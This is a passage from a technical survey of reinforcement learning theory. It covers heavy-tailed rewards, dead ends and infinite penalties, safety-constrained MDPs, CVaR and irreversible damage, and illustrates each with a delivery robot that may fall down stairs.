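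Bubeck and colleagues assumed a finite moment of order α, for some α above 1 and at most 2. The ordinary average is then a poor estimate of an action's value, because one extreme result can distort it badly. If we know only the variance and want a bound that fails at most one time in a million, we have to allow for an error of about 1,000/√n standard deviations in the average of n results. More robust estimates reduce the 1,000 to a modest constant. One of them, the *median of means*, splits the results into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages, so an extreme result spoils only its own block. Another, the *truncated mean*, replaces any result beyond a threshold with zero. The threshold rises as data accumulate, so the estimate eventually takes larger losses into account.

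With these estimates, a finite variance is enough for the usual rates of √K in the worst case and log K for fixed problems. If the variance is infinite, the rates are worse, and Bubeck and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable. The table omits constants, logarithms and the number of actions.

| Finite moment of order α | Extra data needed to halve an error | Worst-case regret, K^(1/α), for a million episodes | Factor multiplying log K when the gap is 0.1 |
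|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 2,048 times | 285,000 | 10 billion |

The lower bound again uses rare, large rewards. For α = 1.5 and a gap of 0.1, each action gives a reward of either 25 or 0, and the probability of 25 is 0.8% for one action and 0.4% for the other. Their average rewards are 0.2 and 0.1, but the learner needs about 800 tries per unit of log K to tell them apart. Accidents that subtract 25 from the return and happen at these two rates would be just as hard to compare.

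The worst-case bound is possible here because Bubeck and colleagues also assume a limit on the size of the moment. If the average of |X|^α is at most σ^α, then every action's average is within σ of zero, and no gap can exceed 2σ. The regret bound is therefore proportional to σ rather than the range.

This can be a great improvement when disasters are rare under every action. If a failure carries a penalty of 1,000 and happens once in 10,000 runs, then with α = 2, σ is about 10, compared with a range of 1,001. If it happens once in a million runs, σ is 1.4. But the limit also has to cover actions that the learner should never take. Driving down the stairs always incurs the penalty, so σ for the robot's building is 1,000, barely below the range. To use a smaller value, the managers would need to know in advance that no available action is likely to cause a disaster.

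### Heavy tails in episodic learning

Most of the theory treats rewards as the easy part to learn. Zhou and colleagues assume that the learner already knows the reward function, since learning it isn't a main obstacle. In *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhuang and Sui (2021) showed that heavy tails make the rewards harder to learn than the transition probabilities. Their regret bounds for episodic learning have one term that grows as √K, from learning the transition probabilities, and another that grows as K^(1/α), from learning the rewards. If α is below 2, the second term eventually dominates. They also proved a lower bound with the same growth in K.

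If we correct a standard algorithm's uncertainty bonuses for heavy tails but keep the ordinary average, the bonuses grow over time until they outweigh every difference between actions, and the algorithm acts at random. Without the correction, it explores too little. In two small test environments with very heavy-tailed noise, Zhuang and Sui found that standard algorithms settled too quickly on poor policies, while versions with truncated rewards kept exploring and found better ones. The noise was symmetric, so huge gains were as common as huge losses. The tests show that truncation helps with erratic measurements, but not how it handles an action whose rare extremes are all disasters.

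Average rewards must still be bounded. For learning without resets, Zhuang and Sui's bound includes a factor equal to the difference between the highest and lowest average reward of any action. They call this factor unavoidable. Individual rewards can be unlimited, but an action with an average reward of −1,000 weakens the guarantee just as it did in the rescaled bound.

*Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) later extended these results to the linear environments described earlier, which can have infinitely many states. The growth was again K^(1/α) + √K, with a matching lower bound, and a finite variance was again enough to recover the rates for bounded rewards. The method fits the rewards with a penalty that grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so extreme rewards have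 less influence.

Their bound also depends on how far rewards stray from their average rather than on how large they are. A reward that is always −1,000 has a large moment but adds no noise, because it never varies. The earlier truncation methods treat such a reward as highly uncertain. Huang and colleagues still assume that the average rewards along any path sum to between zero and a fixed maximum, so the expected harm is limited even though the noise can be unlimited.

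*Quantile of Means* (2026) uses a different method but makes the same assumption. Losses must be non-negative, and their expected total must be at most H under every policy, including the worst one. Under these conditions, the paper shows that its regret bound holds, up to constants, when losses have a finite but unknown variance.

The strongest recent result also covers losses that change from one episode to the next. *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm with a worst-case regret of order σ(K^(1/α) + √K), even if an adversary chooses the losses. If the losses follow a fixed distribution, the regret grows only with log²K, and the algorithm doesn't need to be told which case applies. These bounds leave out factors that are polynomial in S, A and H, so they are not horizon-free. As in the bandit case, σ limits the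 size of the losses for every state and action, and the regret is proportional to it.

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the theorem also requires that, for every threshold, the average of the losses at or below it is not negative. Treating the robot's delivery as a loss of −1 breaks this rule. The managers can satisfy it by instead assigning a loss of 1 to a parcel still undelivered at the end of the episode and a loss of 1,000 to a fall. This works because the states in this setting already record the step number.

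### When the tail itself is unknown

The algorithm also needs to know α and σ. Zhuang and Sui's algorithm required α too, and they suspected that any algorithm would need it unless it made other assumptions. For bandits, *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2026) shows that an algorithm that is not given an upper limit on the moment faces a trade-off between worst-case and fixed-problem guarantees, much as it does when the range is unknown. If α is also unknown, an algorithm can still achieve sublinear regret (regret that grows more slowly than K) for every fixed α above 1, but no algorithm can guarantee this uniformly for all such α. As α approaches 1, K^(1/α) approaches K, and even a learner that never improves has regret proportional to K.

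Below this limit the average itself can be infinite. Suppose an accident costs more than x with probability 1/x. Half of all accidents cost between 1 and 2, a quarter between 2 and 4, an eighth between 4 and 8, and so on. Each group adds at least 0.5 to the average, and there are infinitely many groups, so the average is infinite.

If only the landing carries this risk, a robot with any chance of crossing it has infinite expected regret from the first episode. If every route carries it, because any moving robot might start a fire, every route has a value of minus infinity. Regret is the difference between two values, and minus infinity minus minus infinity is undefined. This is true even if fires are a million times more likely on one route than on another. Bubeck and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every action has a finite average.

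Capping the cost makes the average finite again, but the average may then depend on the cap we choose. With the probabilities above, a cap of a million gives an average cost of 14.8, and a cap of a trillion gives 28.6. If the probability of a cost above x is 1/√x instead, the same two caps give averages of about 2,000 and 2 million. In that second case, a million accidents would probably include one that cost about a trillion, but a learner that has seen only a hundred would have little evidence for choosing between the caps.

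## Infinite penalties, safety constraints and tail risk

The managers may be unwilling to say how many deliveries a hospital visit is worth. They could instead give a fall an infinite penalty, limit how often the robot may fall, or judge each policy by its worst episodes rather than its average.

### When failure costs infinitely much

Infinite costs can arise even if nobody sets an infinite penalty. In a *stochastic shortest path problem*, every step adds a cost until the robot reaches a goal, with no time limit. A planner who knows the transition probabilities looks for the policy with the lowest expected total cost. The standard theory assumes that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) dropped this assumption and allowed dead ends, states from which the goal cannot be reached.

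Suppose the delivery robot receives a penalty of 1 per step. If it falls down the stairs, it stays at the bottom and keeps receiving the penalty forever, so the total penalty for a fall is infinite. This infinite penalty causes no problem while the back corridor is open. The corridor has a total penalty of 7, and every policy that risks a fall has an infinite expected penalty, so the planner picks the corridor.

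If the managers lock the corridor, crossing the landing has an expected cost of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × ∞ = ∞. Idling in the mail room also has a cost of ∞, so the planner can no longer use expected cost to determine which policy is better.

A learner that had to discover the slippery landing for itself would have infinite expected regret, even with the corridor open. The same would be true if accident costs had no finite average. Kolobov and colleagues don't face this problem because their planner is given the probabilities from the start.

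### Giving up at a finite price

Some dead ends have an obvious monetary cost. In one of the paper's examples, somebody has bought an expensive ticket for a concert in another city and remembers it only on the day. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time. A regular airline is much cheaper, but the passenger might miss the connection. Suppose the jet costs $20,000, the airline costs $300 with a 20% chance of arriving too late, and the concert ticket cost $1,000. The airline's expected cost is 300 + 0.2 × 1,000 = $500, so it is the sensible choice.

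In the simplest finite-penalty model, the agent incurs a cost D when it enters a dead end, and the episode ends. However, a state from which the goal is still reachable can then have a higher expected cost than a dead end. Suppose D is 100 and the only action in some state costs 10.1, reaches the goal with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost from that state is 10.1 + 0.9 × 100 = 100.1, which is more than the penalty of 100 for entering a dead end directly.

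Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up. Whenever the expected cost of carrying on is D or more, it pays D and stops. The cost of a state s is then

J(s) = min{ D, lowest value over all actions of (cost of the action + average J of the next state) }.

This is equivalent to adding an action that has a penalty of D and always reaches the goal. Every state now has a guaranteed way to reach the goal, so the standard algorithms work again.

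The paper argues that a larger D wouldn't resolve the paradox, but this is because the action's cost in its example grows with D. If that cost is fixed at 10.1, trying the action has a lower expected cost than giving up whenever D exceeds 101. The rule also limits the expected cost of every state to D. Dividing these expected costs by D gives values between 0 and 1, much like those under bounded total reward.

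### Climbing Everest

The paper's other example is a party of climbers planning to climb Mount Everest. They assign an infinite cost to their own deaths, and every route carries some risk of death, so every route has an infinite expected cost. For such cases, Kolobov and colleagues propose finding the policies with the highest chance of reaching the goal, then choosing the one among them with the lowest expected cost over successful runs.

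The planner first calculates P\*(s), the highest chance of reaching the goal from each state s, and discards every action that would lower it. It then removes the dead ends and solves an ordinary shortest path problem on what remains. In that problem, the chance of moving from s to s′ is its original value multiplied by P\*(s′)/P\*(s), which is the chance of that move given that the run succeeds. In the building with the locked corridor, the robot's best chance of delivering is 0.9. The chance of crossing the landing safely becomes 0.9 × 1/0.9 = 1, and the cost of a successful run is 3.

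This criterion is less cautious than the phrase "infinite penalty" suggests. It ranks staying at base camp, which never gets the climber to the summit, below a policy that reaches the summit one time in a hundred and otherwise kills the climber. It also favors sending the robot across the landing, even if every fall injures somebody, because idling never delivers the parcel. To make the robot wait, the managers would have to change the goal, for example to finishing the run without an injury, and treat an undelivered parcel as an ordinary cost.

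### Replacing infinity with a large number

A high enough finite penalty leads to the same choices as an infinite one. Suppose a safer route has a chance p₁ of reaching the goal and an average cost of c₁, not counting the penalty, while a riskier and cheaper route has p₂ and c₂. Their total expected costs are c₁ + (1 − p₁)D and c₂ + (1 − p₂)D, so the safer route is better if

D > (c₁ − c₂)/(p₁ − p₂).

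In the paper's example, one action costs 3 and always reaches the goal, while the other costs 1 and succeeds half the time. Both have an expected cost of 3 when the penalty for failing, D, is at the threshold of (3 − 1)/(1 − 0.5) = 4. At that threshold, a planner that considers only expected cost might choose the action that fails half the time. Kolobov and colleagues proved that every problem of this kind has a finite threshold above which the optimal policies are the same as for an infinite penalty.

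They compared the two models on 21 problems from international planning competitions, most of which had unavoidable dead ends. A penalty of 500, chosen by inspecting the problems, gave policies that were optimal under both criteria in all 21. The finite-penalty version was also at least ten times as fast to solve. The infinite-penalty algorithm was slowest when every dead end was avoidable, because it might have to examine every reachable state and every action to confirm that success was certain.

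Raising the penalty from 500 to 500 million changed solution times by a factor of at most 1.5. The change was this small because shortcuts identified most dead ends in advance. Without them, the times rose by orders of magnitude. Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the penalty, but say that a good value is usually easy to guess.

Guessing a large enough penalty is harder for a learner, which doesn't know each route's chance of success in advance. If two routes differ in cost by 1 and in their chance of success by one in a million, the penalty has to exceed a million for the safer route to be preferred. A very high guess would also weaken the regret bound, as any large finite cost does.

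Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, objects to both finite and infinite penalties for failure. A finite penalty leaves the resulting policy's failure probability unclear. An infinite penalty may make the planner too conservative, so that it would send a robot on a thousand-step detour to reduce the risk of failure from two in a billion to one in a billion.

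Otsubo instead minimizes cost among policies whose failure probability is at most some chosen limit. The best policy may then have to be random. If the goal is the shortest route and the robot may fail in at most 5% of runs, it can toss a coin to choose between the corridor, which is always safe, and the landing, where it falls 10% of the time.

### Safety budgets

Learning theorists use a similar idea in the *constrained Markov decision process*. Each step has a reward and a separate safety cost. The learner tries to maximize its expected total reward while keeping the expected total safety cost of an episode within a budget B. For the robot, a fall could have a safety cost of 1 and everything else 0. A budget of 0.01 then allows one fall per hundred episodes on average.

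In the building with the locked corridor, crossing the landing earns 0.9 deliveries and causes 0.1 falls on average. With a budget of 0.01 falls per episode, the best policy crosses in a tenth of the episodes and idles in the rest, earning 0.09 deliveries per episode. Allowing one more fall would bring nine more deliveries, so the budget implies a penalty of 9 per fall, the same break-even penalty as before. Many algorithms search for this penalty, raising it when estimated falls are over budget and lowering it when they are under.

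Earlier algorithms had regret of order √K, but they could also exceed the safety budget by a total of order √K. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) showed how to stay within the budget in every episode, with high probability. The algorithm must start with a policy known to be strictly safe, meaning that its expected safety cost, c₀, is below B. In the building with the locked corridor, the robot could use idling, which has c₀ = 0.

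The algorithm plays only the safe policy until it has enough data to be confident that this policy leaves some of the budget unused. It then considers every policy that would stay within budget even if the safety costs were as high as the data plausibly allow, and picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. At first this policy might idle in almost every episode and rarely try the landing. The data from those tries reduce the uncertainty about the landing, so the robot can cross more often.

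Falls can still happen with zero violation, because the budget limits only the expected number of falls under each episode's policy. With a budget of 0.01, a million episodes can include about 10,000 falls without any violation. The managers can't avoid this by setting the budget to zero, because the theorem requires a policy strictly below budget and safety costs are never negative.

A small budget also weakens the guarantee. Without constants, logarithms and lower-order terms, the regret bound is

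H³√(S³AK)/(B − c₀).

For five states, five actions, 20 steps and a million episodes, the regret bound is 2 × 10¹⁰. A robot that idled throughout would lose only 90,000 deliveries compared with the best policy within the budget. The bound on the number of episodes spent on the safe policy alone is about 10¹², or 2.7 million years at a thousand episodes a day. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) lowers the regret bound by a factor of √(SH), which is 10 here, but its bound also divides by the unused part of the budget.

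### Violations that cancel out

Liu and colleagues also gave an algorithm for a learner that knows the safety cost of some strictly safe policy but not the policy itself. The algorithm starts with a tighter budget and relaxes it as data accumulate. It goes over budget in some early episodes, but the total violation stays below a limit that doesn't grow with K. For the robot, this limit is about 2 × 10¹³ falls, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

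Their measure of total violation lets safe episodes compensate for unsafe ones. Suppose the robot has a 2% chance of falling in each of 1,000 episodes and no chance in the next 1,000. The average is 1%, so with a budget of 0.01 the total violation is zero. If we count only each episode's excess over the budget, the total is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) calls this stricter measure *strong violation* and gives the example of automated anesthesia, where a few severe breaches may cause irreversible harm that later good performance can't offset.

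In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), strong violation and regret both grow as K^0.93 over K episodes, which is about 380,000 for a million episodes, ignoring other factors. Zuo and colleagues reduced this to logarithmic growth for strong violation and K^(5/6) for regret, or 100,000 for a million episodes. Their algorithm doesn't need a known safe policy, though one must exist. Its safety margin shrinks no faster than the errors it has to cover, so it protects each episode separately.

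According to Zuo and colleagues, Stradi and colleagues had already combined near-constant strong violation with regret of order √K in 2025, but their measure of regret allows cancellation. An unsafe policy can earn more than the best safe one, and the surplus can offset losses in other episodes. Zuo and colleagues use a measure that rules out this cancellation. They also guarantee that the latest policy approaches the best one, whereas the earlier guarantee was for an average of policies.

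Other recent work bounds the number of episodes a learner needs before it can recommend a good policy. Liu, Li and Yang (2026) proved in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* that SAH³/ε² episodes are enough if the policy may fall short of the best reward by ε and exceed the safety budget by ε. This is no more than learning requires without a safety budget when each step can earn up to 1. But with a budget of 0.01, an ε of 0.01 allows the robot to fall twice as often as the managers intended.

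If the recommended policy must stay strictly within budget, the number of episodes rises to SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ is the gap between the budget and the lowest achievable safety cost. For the robot, ζ is 0.01, so this requirement multiplies the number of episodes by (H/ζ)², or four million. The guarantee applies only to the recommended policy, so the learner may still exceed the budget while it collects data.

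A budget for the whole episode also lets the learner mix safe and dangerous actions as long as the average is low enough. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, 2026) studies limits that apply to every step, so the learner has to find out which actions are safe. The total violation is at most H√(SAK) + S²AH², up to constant and logarithmic factors. If safe and unsafe actions are clearly different, another bound grows only with powers of log K.

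### Safety costs have a scale too

With a separate safety cost, the managers don't have to decide how many deliveries a fall is worth, but they still have to compare different kinds of harm. In the papers by Liu and colleagues from 2021 and 2026, each step's average safety cost lies between 0 and 1, so an episode of H steps has an expected safety cost of at most H, however serious the accident.

Suppose the robot could also start a fire, and the managers consider a fire as bad as 1,000 falls. If a fire has a safety cost of 1, a fall must have a safety cost of 0.001, and a budget of 0.01 falls becomes 0.00001. The gap between the budget and a perfectly safe policy shrinks by the same factor. This makes the 2021 regret bound 1,000 times as large, and the 2026 requirement for a policy strictly within budget a million times as large. The earlier guarantees deteriorated at the same rates when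 the managers raised the penalty inside the return.

### Conditional value at risk

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction τ of episodes. At τ = 100% it is the ordinary average, and as τ approaches zero it approaches the worst possible return.

A policy that fails once in 100 episodes, with a return of 0 for a failure and 1 otherwise, has an average return of 0.99. Its CVaR at the 5% level is the average over the worst five episodes in 100, which are one failure and four successes, so it is 4/5 = 0.8. At the 1% level, only the failure counts and the CVaR is 0.

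The general formula is

CVaR(X) = max over b of { b − E[(b − X)⁺]/τ }.

Here X is the return, b is a target, and (b − X)⁺ is the shortfall, the amount by which the return falls below the target, or 0 if it doesn't. With a target of 1, the policy's average shortfall is 0.01. At the 5% level this gives 1 − 0.01/0.05 = 0.8, the highest value for any target. At the 1% level, every target between 0 and 1 gives 0.

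Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, measured regret as the sum over all episodes of the difference between the best achievable CVaR and the CVaR of the learner's policy. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead applies CVaR to the regret itself. In the 2023 paper, the learner tracks how much more reward it needs to reach its target, because the best action may depend on this amount. The effect of rewards on this amount is known, so the learner doesn't need to explore it.

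The paper's general regret bound is √(SAK)/τ. If returns have a continuous distribution in which no range of values is too unlikely, the bound improves to √(SAK/τ), which matches the paper's lower bound up to logarithms. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so these leading terms don't grow with the horizon. The table evaluates both bounds for the robot's ten states, five actions and million episodes, leaving out constants, logarithms and lower-order terms.

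| Level τ | CVaR of a policy that fails once in 100 | √(SAK)/τ | √(SAK/τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99 | 7,071 | 7,071 |
| 5% | 0.8 | 141,000 | 31,600 |
| 1% | 0 | 707,000 | 70,700 |

Regret rises at low CVaR levels because small differences in the failure rate matter more but are hard to detect. If two actions fail 1% and 0.5% of the time, their averages differ by 0.005, but their CVaRs at the 1% level are 0 and 0.5. The learner needs hundreds of tries to tell them apart and loses 0.5 on each try of the worse action.

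The robot's return is either 0 or 1, so it doesn't satisfy the continuity condition. *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, 2026) proves that the same algorithm achieves the better rate without that condition. A target of 0 always scores 0, so the algorithm's chosen target must have an estimated score of at least 0. By the formula, its estimated average shortfall is then at most τ. As with the failure costs in the small-loss bounds, the variance is no larger than the average, so the variances over K episodes add up to about τK instead of K, apart from estimation errors. This reduces the leading term from √(SAK)/τ to √(SAK/τ).

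The remaining terms, (SAHK^(1/4) + S²AH)/τ, still depend on the horizon. At the 1% level they total about 4.2 million over the robot's million episodes, so the full bound is uninformative. Under Chen's condition, the leading term dominates only after about 4 × 10¹² episodes.

### Why CVaR can't go below zero

At level τ, CVaR is the lowest average return obtainable by multiplying each outcome's probability by at most 1/τ while keeping the total probability at 1. Suppose failure returns 0, success returns 1, and the chance of failure is 1%. At the 5% level, we can raise that chance to 20%, which gives a CVaR of 0.8. CVaR is still an average of possible returns, so it can't be negative if they all lie between 0 and 1.

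For a policy that fails with probability p, earning 0 if it fails and 1 otherwise, the CVaR at level τ is 1 − p/τ as long as p is at most τ. This equals the average return the policy would have if each failure earned 1 − 1/τ instead of 0, which is −99 at the 1% level. So CVaR acts like a large penalty while failures are rare. Once p reaches τ, the score is 0 and more frequent failures don't lower it. At the 1% level, a policy that fails in 1% of episodes scores the same as one that fails in every episode.

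This affects how many fatal errors a CVaR guarantee allows. With the back corridor open, the best CVaR is 1, and an episode in which the robot falls with probability p adds p/τ to the regret, up to a maximum of 1. At the 1% level, the leading term of the regret bound is 70,700. If the robot never plays a policy with more than a 1% chance of falling, this term allows at most 707 falls on average, a tenth of what the ordinary regret bound allows. But it also allows 70,700 episodes in which the robot drives straight down the stairs, ten times as many as the ordinary bound.

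A lost parcel and a serious injury also count the same in CVaR if both have a return of 0. If the managers set the return for an injury to −1,000, a policy that injures somebody once in 100 episodes would have a CVaR of −1,000 at the 1% level. But rescaling the returns to fit the theorem would again multiply the leading term by 1,001, to about 71 million.

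## When damage lasts into later episodes

However much a fall has cost so far, the robot has always started its next run in the mail room, undamaged. Now suppose that a fall destroys the robot and the managers can't afford another. Each episode still earns between 0 and 1, so bounded total reward still holds. But a fall in episode k now loses the reward of that episode and of every later one, up to

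K − k + 1.

In a run of a million episodes, a fall in episode 100 prevents up to 999,901 deliveries, while the same fall in the last episode prevents 1. Early mistakes therefore do the most damage, and the robot makes them when it has the least data.

### How ordinary regret misses the loss

The usual definition of regret compares the learner's policy with the best policy from the state in which the episode began. A destroyed robot begins every later episode at the foot of the stairs, where even the best policy earns 0, so those episodes add nothing to its regret. Its total regret is therefore at most 1 if it destroys itself in the first episode. Damage can't carry over between episodes in the setting of Zhou and colleagues, because each starting state comes from the same fixed distribution whatever the learner did before. Plaut and colleagues note that some definitions of regret count an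 agent as successful even after it has permanently limited itself to low reward, since all its remaining actions are equally good.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a different measure, *policy regret*. It compares the learner's total with the total it would have had by following one fixed rule from the start, including all the later consequences of that rule. They studied bandits in which the loss in each round can depend on every earlier choice. A learner might find an action that makes every option as bad as possible in the next round. By repeating that action, it can keep its ordinary regret constant for ever, because the alternatives always look just as bad. Policy regret includes this damage, just as it includes all 999,901 deliveries the destroyed robot misses. In the rest of this section, "regret" means policy regret.

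### Heaven or Hell

In Plaut and colleagues' "Heaven or Hell" problem, the learner must choose blindly between two permanent outcomes. If these are worth 1 and 0 per episode, the wrong choice loses 1 in every episode. Any learner must pick one of the two actions with probability at least one half. If that action leads to Hell, the expected regret over K episodes is at least K/2, or 500,000 over a million episodes. This bound grows linearly with K, so no learner can guarantee sublinear regret. Arora and colleagues proved this with an environment in which the first action fixes all later losses and the learner's ordinary regret is zero.

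Refusing to choose doesn't solve the problem. Let the robot earn 0.5 per episode by staying in the mail room, next to a single unopened door that leads to 1 per episode for ever or to 0 for ever. If it opens the door in episode t, its regret is

- 0.5 × (t − 1) if the door leads to Heaven, because it waited too long;
- 0.5 × (K − t + 1) if the door leads to Hell, because it should have kept waiting.

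The regrets in the two cases add up to K/2 for every t, and also if the robot never opens the door. More caution therefore lowers the regret in one case but raises it by the same amount in the other, and at least one of the two regrets is K/4 or more.

In the earlier example of ten rooms, the learner died about 20 times before it found a safe route. Without resets, it has to pick the one safe door out of five in all ten rooms on its first attempt, and the chance of that is about 1 in 9.8 million.

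Plaut and colleagues list two alternatives to the usual assumption that every error is recoverable. Some researchers give the learner enough prior knowledge to avoid disaster, such as the exact list of forbidden actions. A few, including Plaut and colleagues, let the learner ask a mentor for help.

### Charging for each error

Much damage lasts into later episodes but isn't permanent. Suppose a robot that falls has to lie at the foot of the stairs until a mechanic comes, and so loses up to m episodes, including the one in which it fell.

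One approach is to run an ordinary algorithm in the undamaged episodes and write off the others. The undamaged episodes form a standard episodic problem, so the leading term of the regret bound allows at most √(SAK) falls that each lose a whole delivery, or 7,071 for the robot. Charging m for each fall gives a total of

m√(SAK).

With m = 100 this is already 707,000. It exceeds K, the most the robot could lose, once m passes √(K/(SA)), or about 141.

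The algorithm also has the wrong objective, because it maximizes deliveries only within the current episode. If the robot is still in the mail room with five steps left, the algorithm will learn to risk the landing, which gains 0.9 deliveries on average. But one attempt in ten ends in a fall, which could now prevent deliveries in another 99 episodes, for an average loss of up to 9.9 deliveries per attempt. When only losses within the episode counted, a late fall added almost nothing to the total, so the limit of 7,071 doesn't cover these falls either.

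### Merging episodes

A better approach is to treat the m episodes between two visits by the mechanic as one long episode. There are then K/m long episodes, and each can earn up to m. We divide all rewards by m to satisfy bounded total reward, apply the horizon-free bound, and multiply by m to return to the original units:

m × √(SA × K/m) = √(mSAK).

With m = 100, the robot has 10,000 long episodes of 2,000 steps each, and the bound is about 70,700, a tenth of the figure obtained by assigning a loss to each error. The improvement comes entirely from horizon-free theory, in which making an episode a hundred times as long does not itself raise the bound. Only the larger return and the smaller number of episodes affect it.

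The learner now also has the right goal, because it is measured against the best policy for the whole period between visits. With five steps left for the current parcel, that policy risks the landing only if fewer than nine further episodes remain before the mechanic comes.

The table uses the robot's ten states, five actions and million episodes. Its last column adds the burn-in term of the 2021 bound, which is 500 for returns of at most 1 and therefore 500m here. The figures again omit constants and logarithms.

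| Episodes between true resets (m) | Long episodes | Charging per error, m√(SAK) | Merging, √(mSAK) | Merging, with burn-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 7,071 | 7,071 | 7,571 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 70,700 | 22,400 | 27,400 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 707,000 | 70,700 | 121,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.1 million | 224,000 | 724,000 |
| 20,000 | 50 | 141 million | 1 million | 11 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 7.1 billion | 7.1 million | 507 million |

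The leading term alone is below the trivial limit of a million only if there are more than SA = 50 long episodes. Including the burn-in term raises the number of long episodes the robot needs to about 700.

No algorithm can improve much on √(mSAK) in the worst case. The environment could be a contextual bandit in which each choice decides what the learner earns over the next m episodes. This bandit has K/m rounds instead of K, and its returns are m times as large, so the standard lower bound of √(SAK) becomes m√(SAK/m) = √(mSAK), provided there are enough rounds.

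### What merging requires

Merging episodes into longer ones works only if a true reset happens every m episodes. If the damage from each fall merely wears off after m episodes, a fall at the end of one long episode would spoil most of the next.

Arora and colleagues dealt with damage that wears off in this way. They considered bandits in which each loss depends only on the current choice and the previous m. Their method takes any standard bandit algorithm and makes it repeat each chosen action for a batch of τ rounds, then reports only the average loss to the algorithm. The first m rounds of a batch may still suffer from the previous batch, but the rest reflect the new action alone. If the original algorithm has a regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, then over T rounds the batched version has a regret of at most

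τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The middle term accounts for the lack of a true reset, since each of the T/τ batches can lose up to m to leftover damage. With two routes, a million rounds, m = 100 and batches of 1,000 rounds, a standard algorithm gives a regret bound of about 200,000. The best batch length grows with T, and with that length the regret grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T.

A learner that rarely changes its policy loses reward to leftover damage less often. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) applies this idea to a learner facing an opponent who adapts to its recent policies. The algorithm keeps each policy for a stretch of episodes. The maximum length doubles with each stretch, but a stretch ends early if the data contradict the model behind the policy. The regret grows as √T, and the length of the opponent's memory, m, adds only a term proportional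 to m log T. The result covers a building whose staff gradually change how they treat the robot, but not a bent axle, because the opponent responds to the learner's policies rather than to what happened in a particular run, and the physical state resets after each episode.

Merging also requires that the existing states still describe the robot completely. The state "foot of the stairs" is enough for a fallen robot that lies still until the mechanic comes. But if the robot keeps driving with a bent axle, every state needs a damaged version, which doubles S and multiplies the leading term of the regret bound by √2.

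The table also leaves out that the robot returns to the mail room every 20 steps, although its ten states don't include a clock. Adding one would give 200 states and, for m = 100, a burn-in term of 20 million. The managers can avoid needing a clock by sending the robot for its next parcel as soon as it delivers the last one. A lucky robot could then make 666 deliveries in 2,000 steps by crossing the landing every time. This raises the maximum return from 100 to 666 and the bound, including its burn-in term, to about 804,000. The bound is still informative, because a robot that always took the back corridor would now make 2.85 million deliveries.

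Finally, the transition probabilities must stay the same throughout the long episode. If they could change from step to step, the bound for ordinary episodes would be √(SAHK), and merging would turn it into m√(SAHK). For m = 100 the merged bound is about 3.2 million, which is no improvement on counting the damage from each error separately.

### A single long episode

If no true reset ever happens, then m = K, and merging combines all the episodes into one. The bound becomes K√(SA), or about 7.1 million deliveries, though the robot could make at most a million. The theorem of Zhou and colleagues formally covers any number of episodes, including one. But for a single episode of the robot's problem, its burn-in term is 12.5 billion, while the loss can't exceed 1.

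A better proof wouldn't solve the problem of lasting damage, because Heaven or Hell is an example of it. Horizon-free theory allows long episodes but still needs many of them. After a robot falls, additional steps give it more data about the states it can still reach, but none about the route it would have taken if it hadn't fallen. It can try that route only after a reset.

The 2026 algorithm counts episodes in the same way. It treats a combination of state and action as learned only after exploring successfully from that combination in 10,000 × ln(1/δ) separate episodes, where δ is a small failure probability chosen in advance. With δ = 0.01, that is about 46,000 episodes for each of the robot's 50 combinations. Each episode counts toward at most one combination, however long it lasts.

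### The survival bandit

Damage can also accumulate from ordinary losses. In *The Survival Bandit Problem*, Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022) studied a learner that starts with a *budget* B. In each round it picks an action and adds the resulting reward, between −1 and 1, to its budget. If the budget reaches zero, the learner is ruined and the process stops. Their main example is a medical trial that has to end if its total effect on patients becomes more harmful than an ethics committee allows. The learner can lose at most 1 per round, but a series of bad rounds can end the process and deprive it of everything it would have earned later.

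Consider an action (an "arm", in the language of slot machines) that wins 1 with probability 60% and loses 1 otherwise. Let q be the chance that the budget ever falls one unit below its present level. This happens immediately with probability 0.4. After a win, the budget has to fall by two units instead, which has probability q². So

q = 0.4 + 0.6q²,

and the solutions are q = 1 and q = 2/3. The second is correct, because the budget tends to rise. With a budget of 3, the learner has to fall by one unit three times, so the probability of ruin is (2/3)³ = 8/27, or about 0.30. With a budget of 10 it is under 2%. This learner already knows the best action and makes no mistakes, yet it is ruined almost a third of the time.

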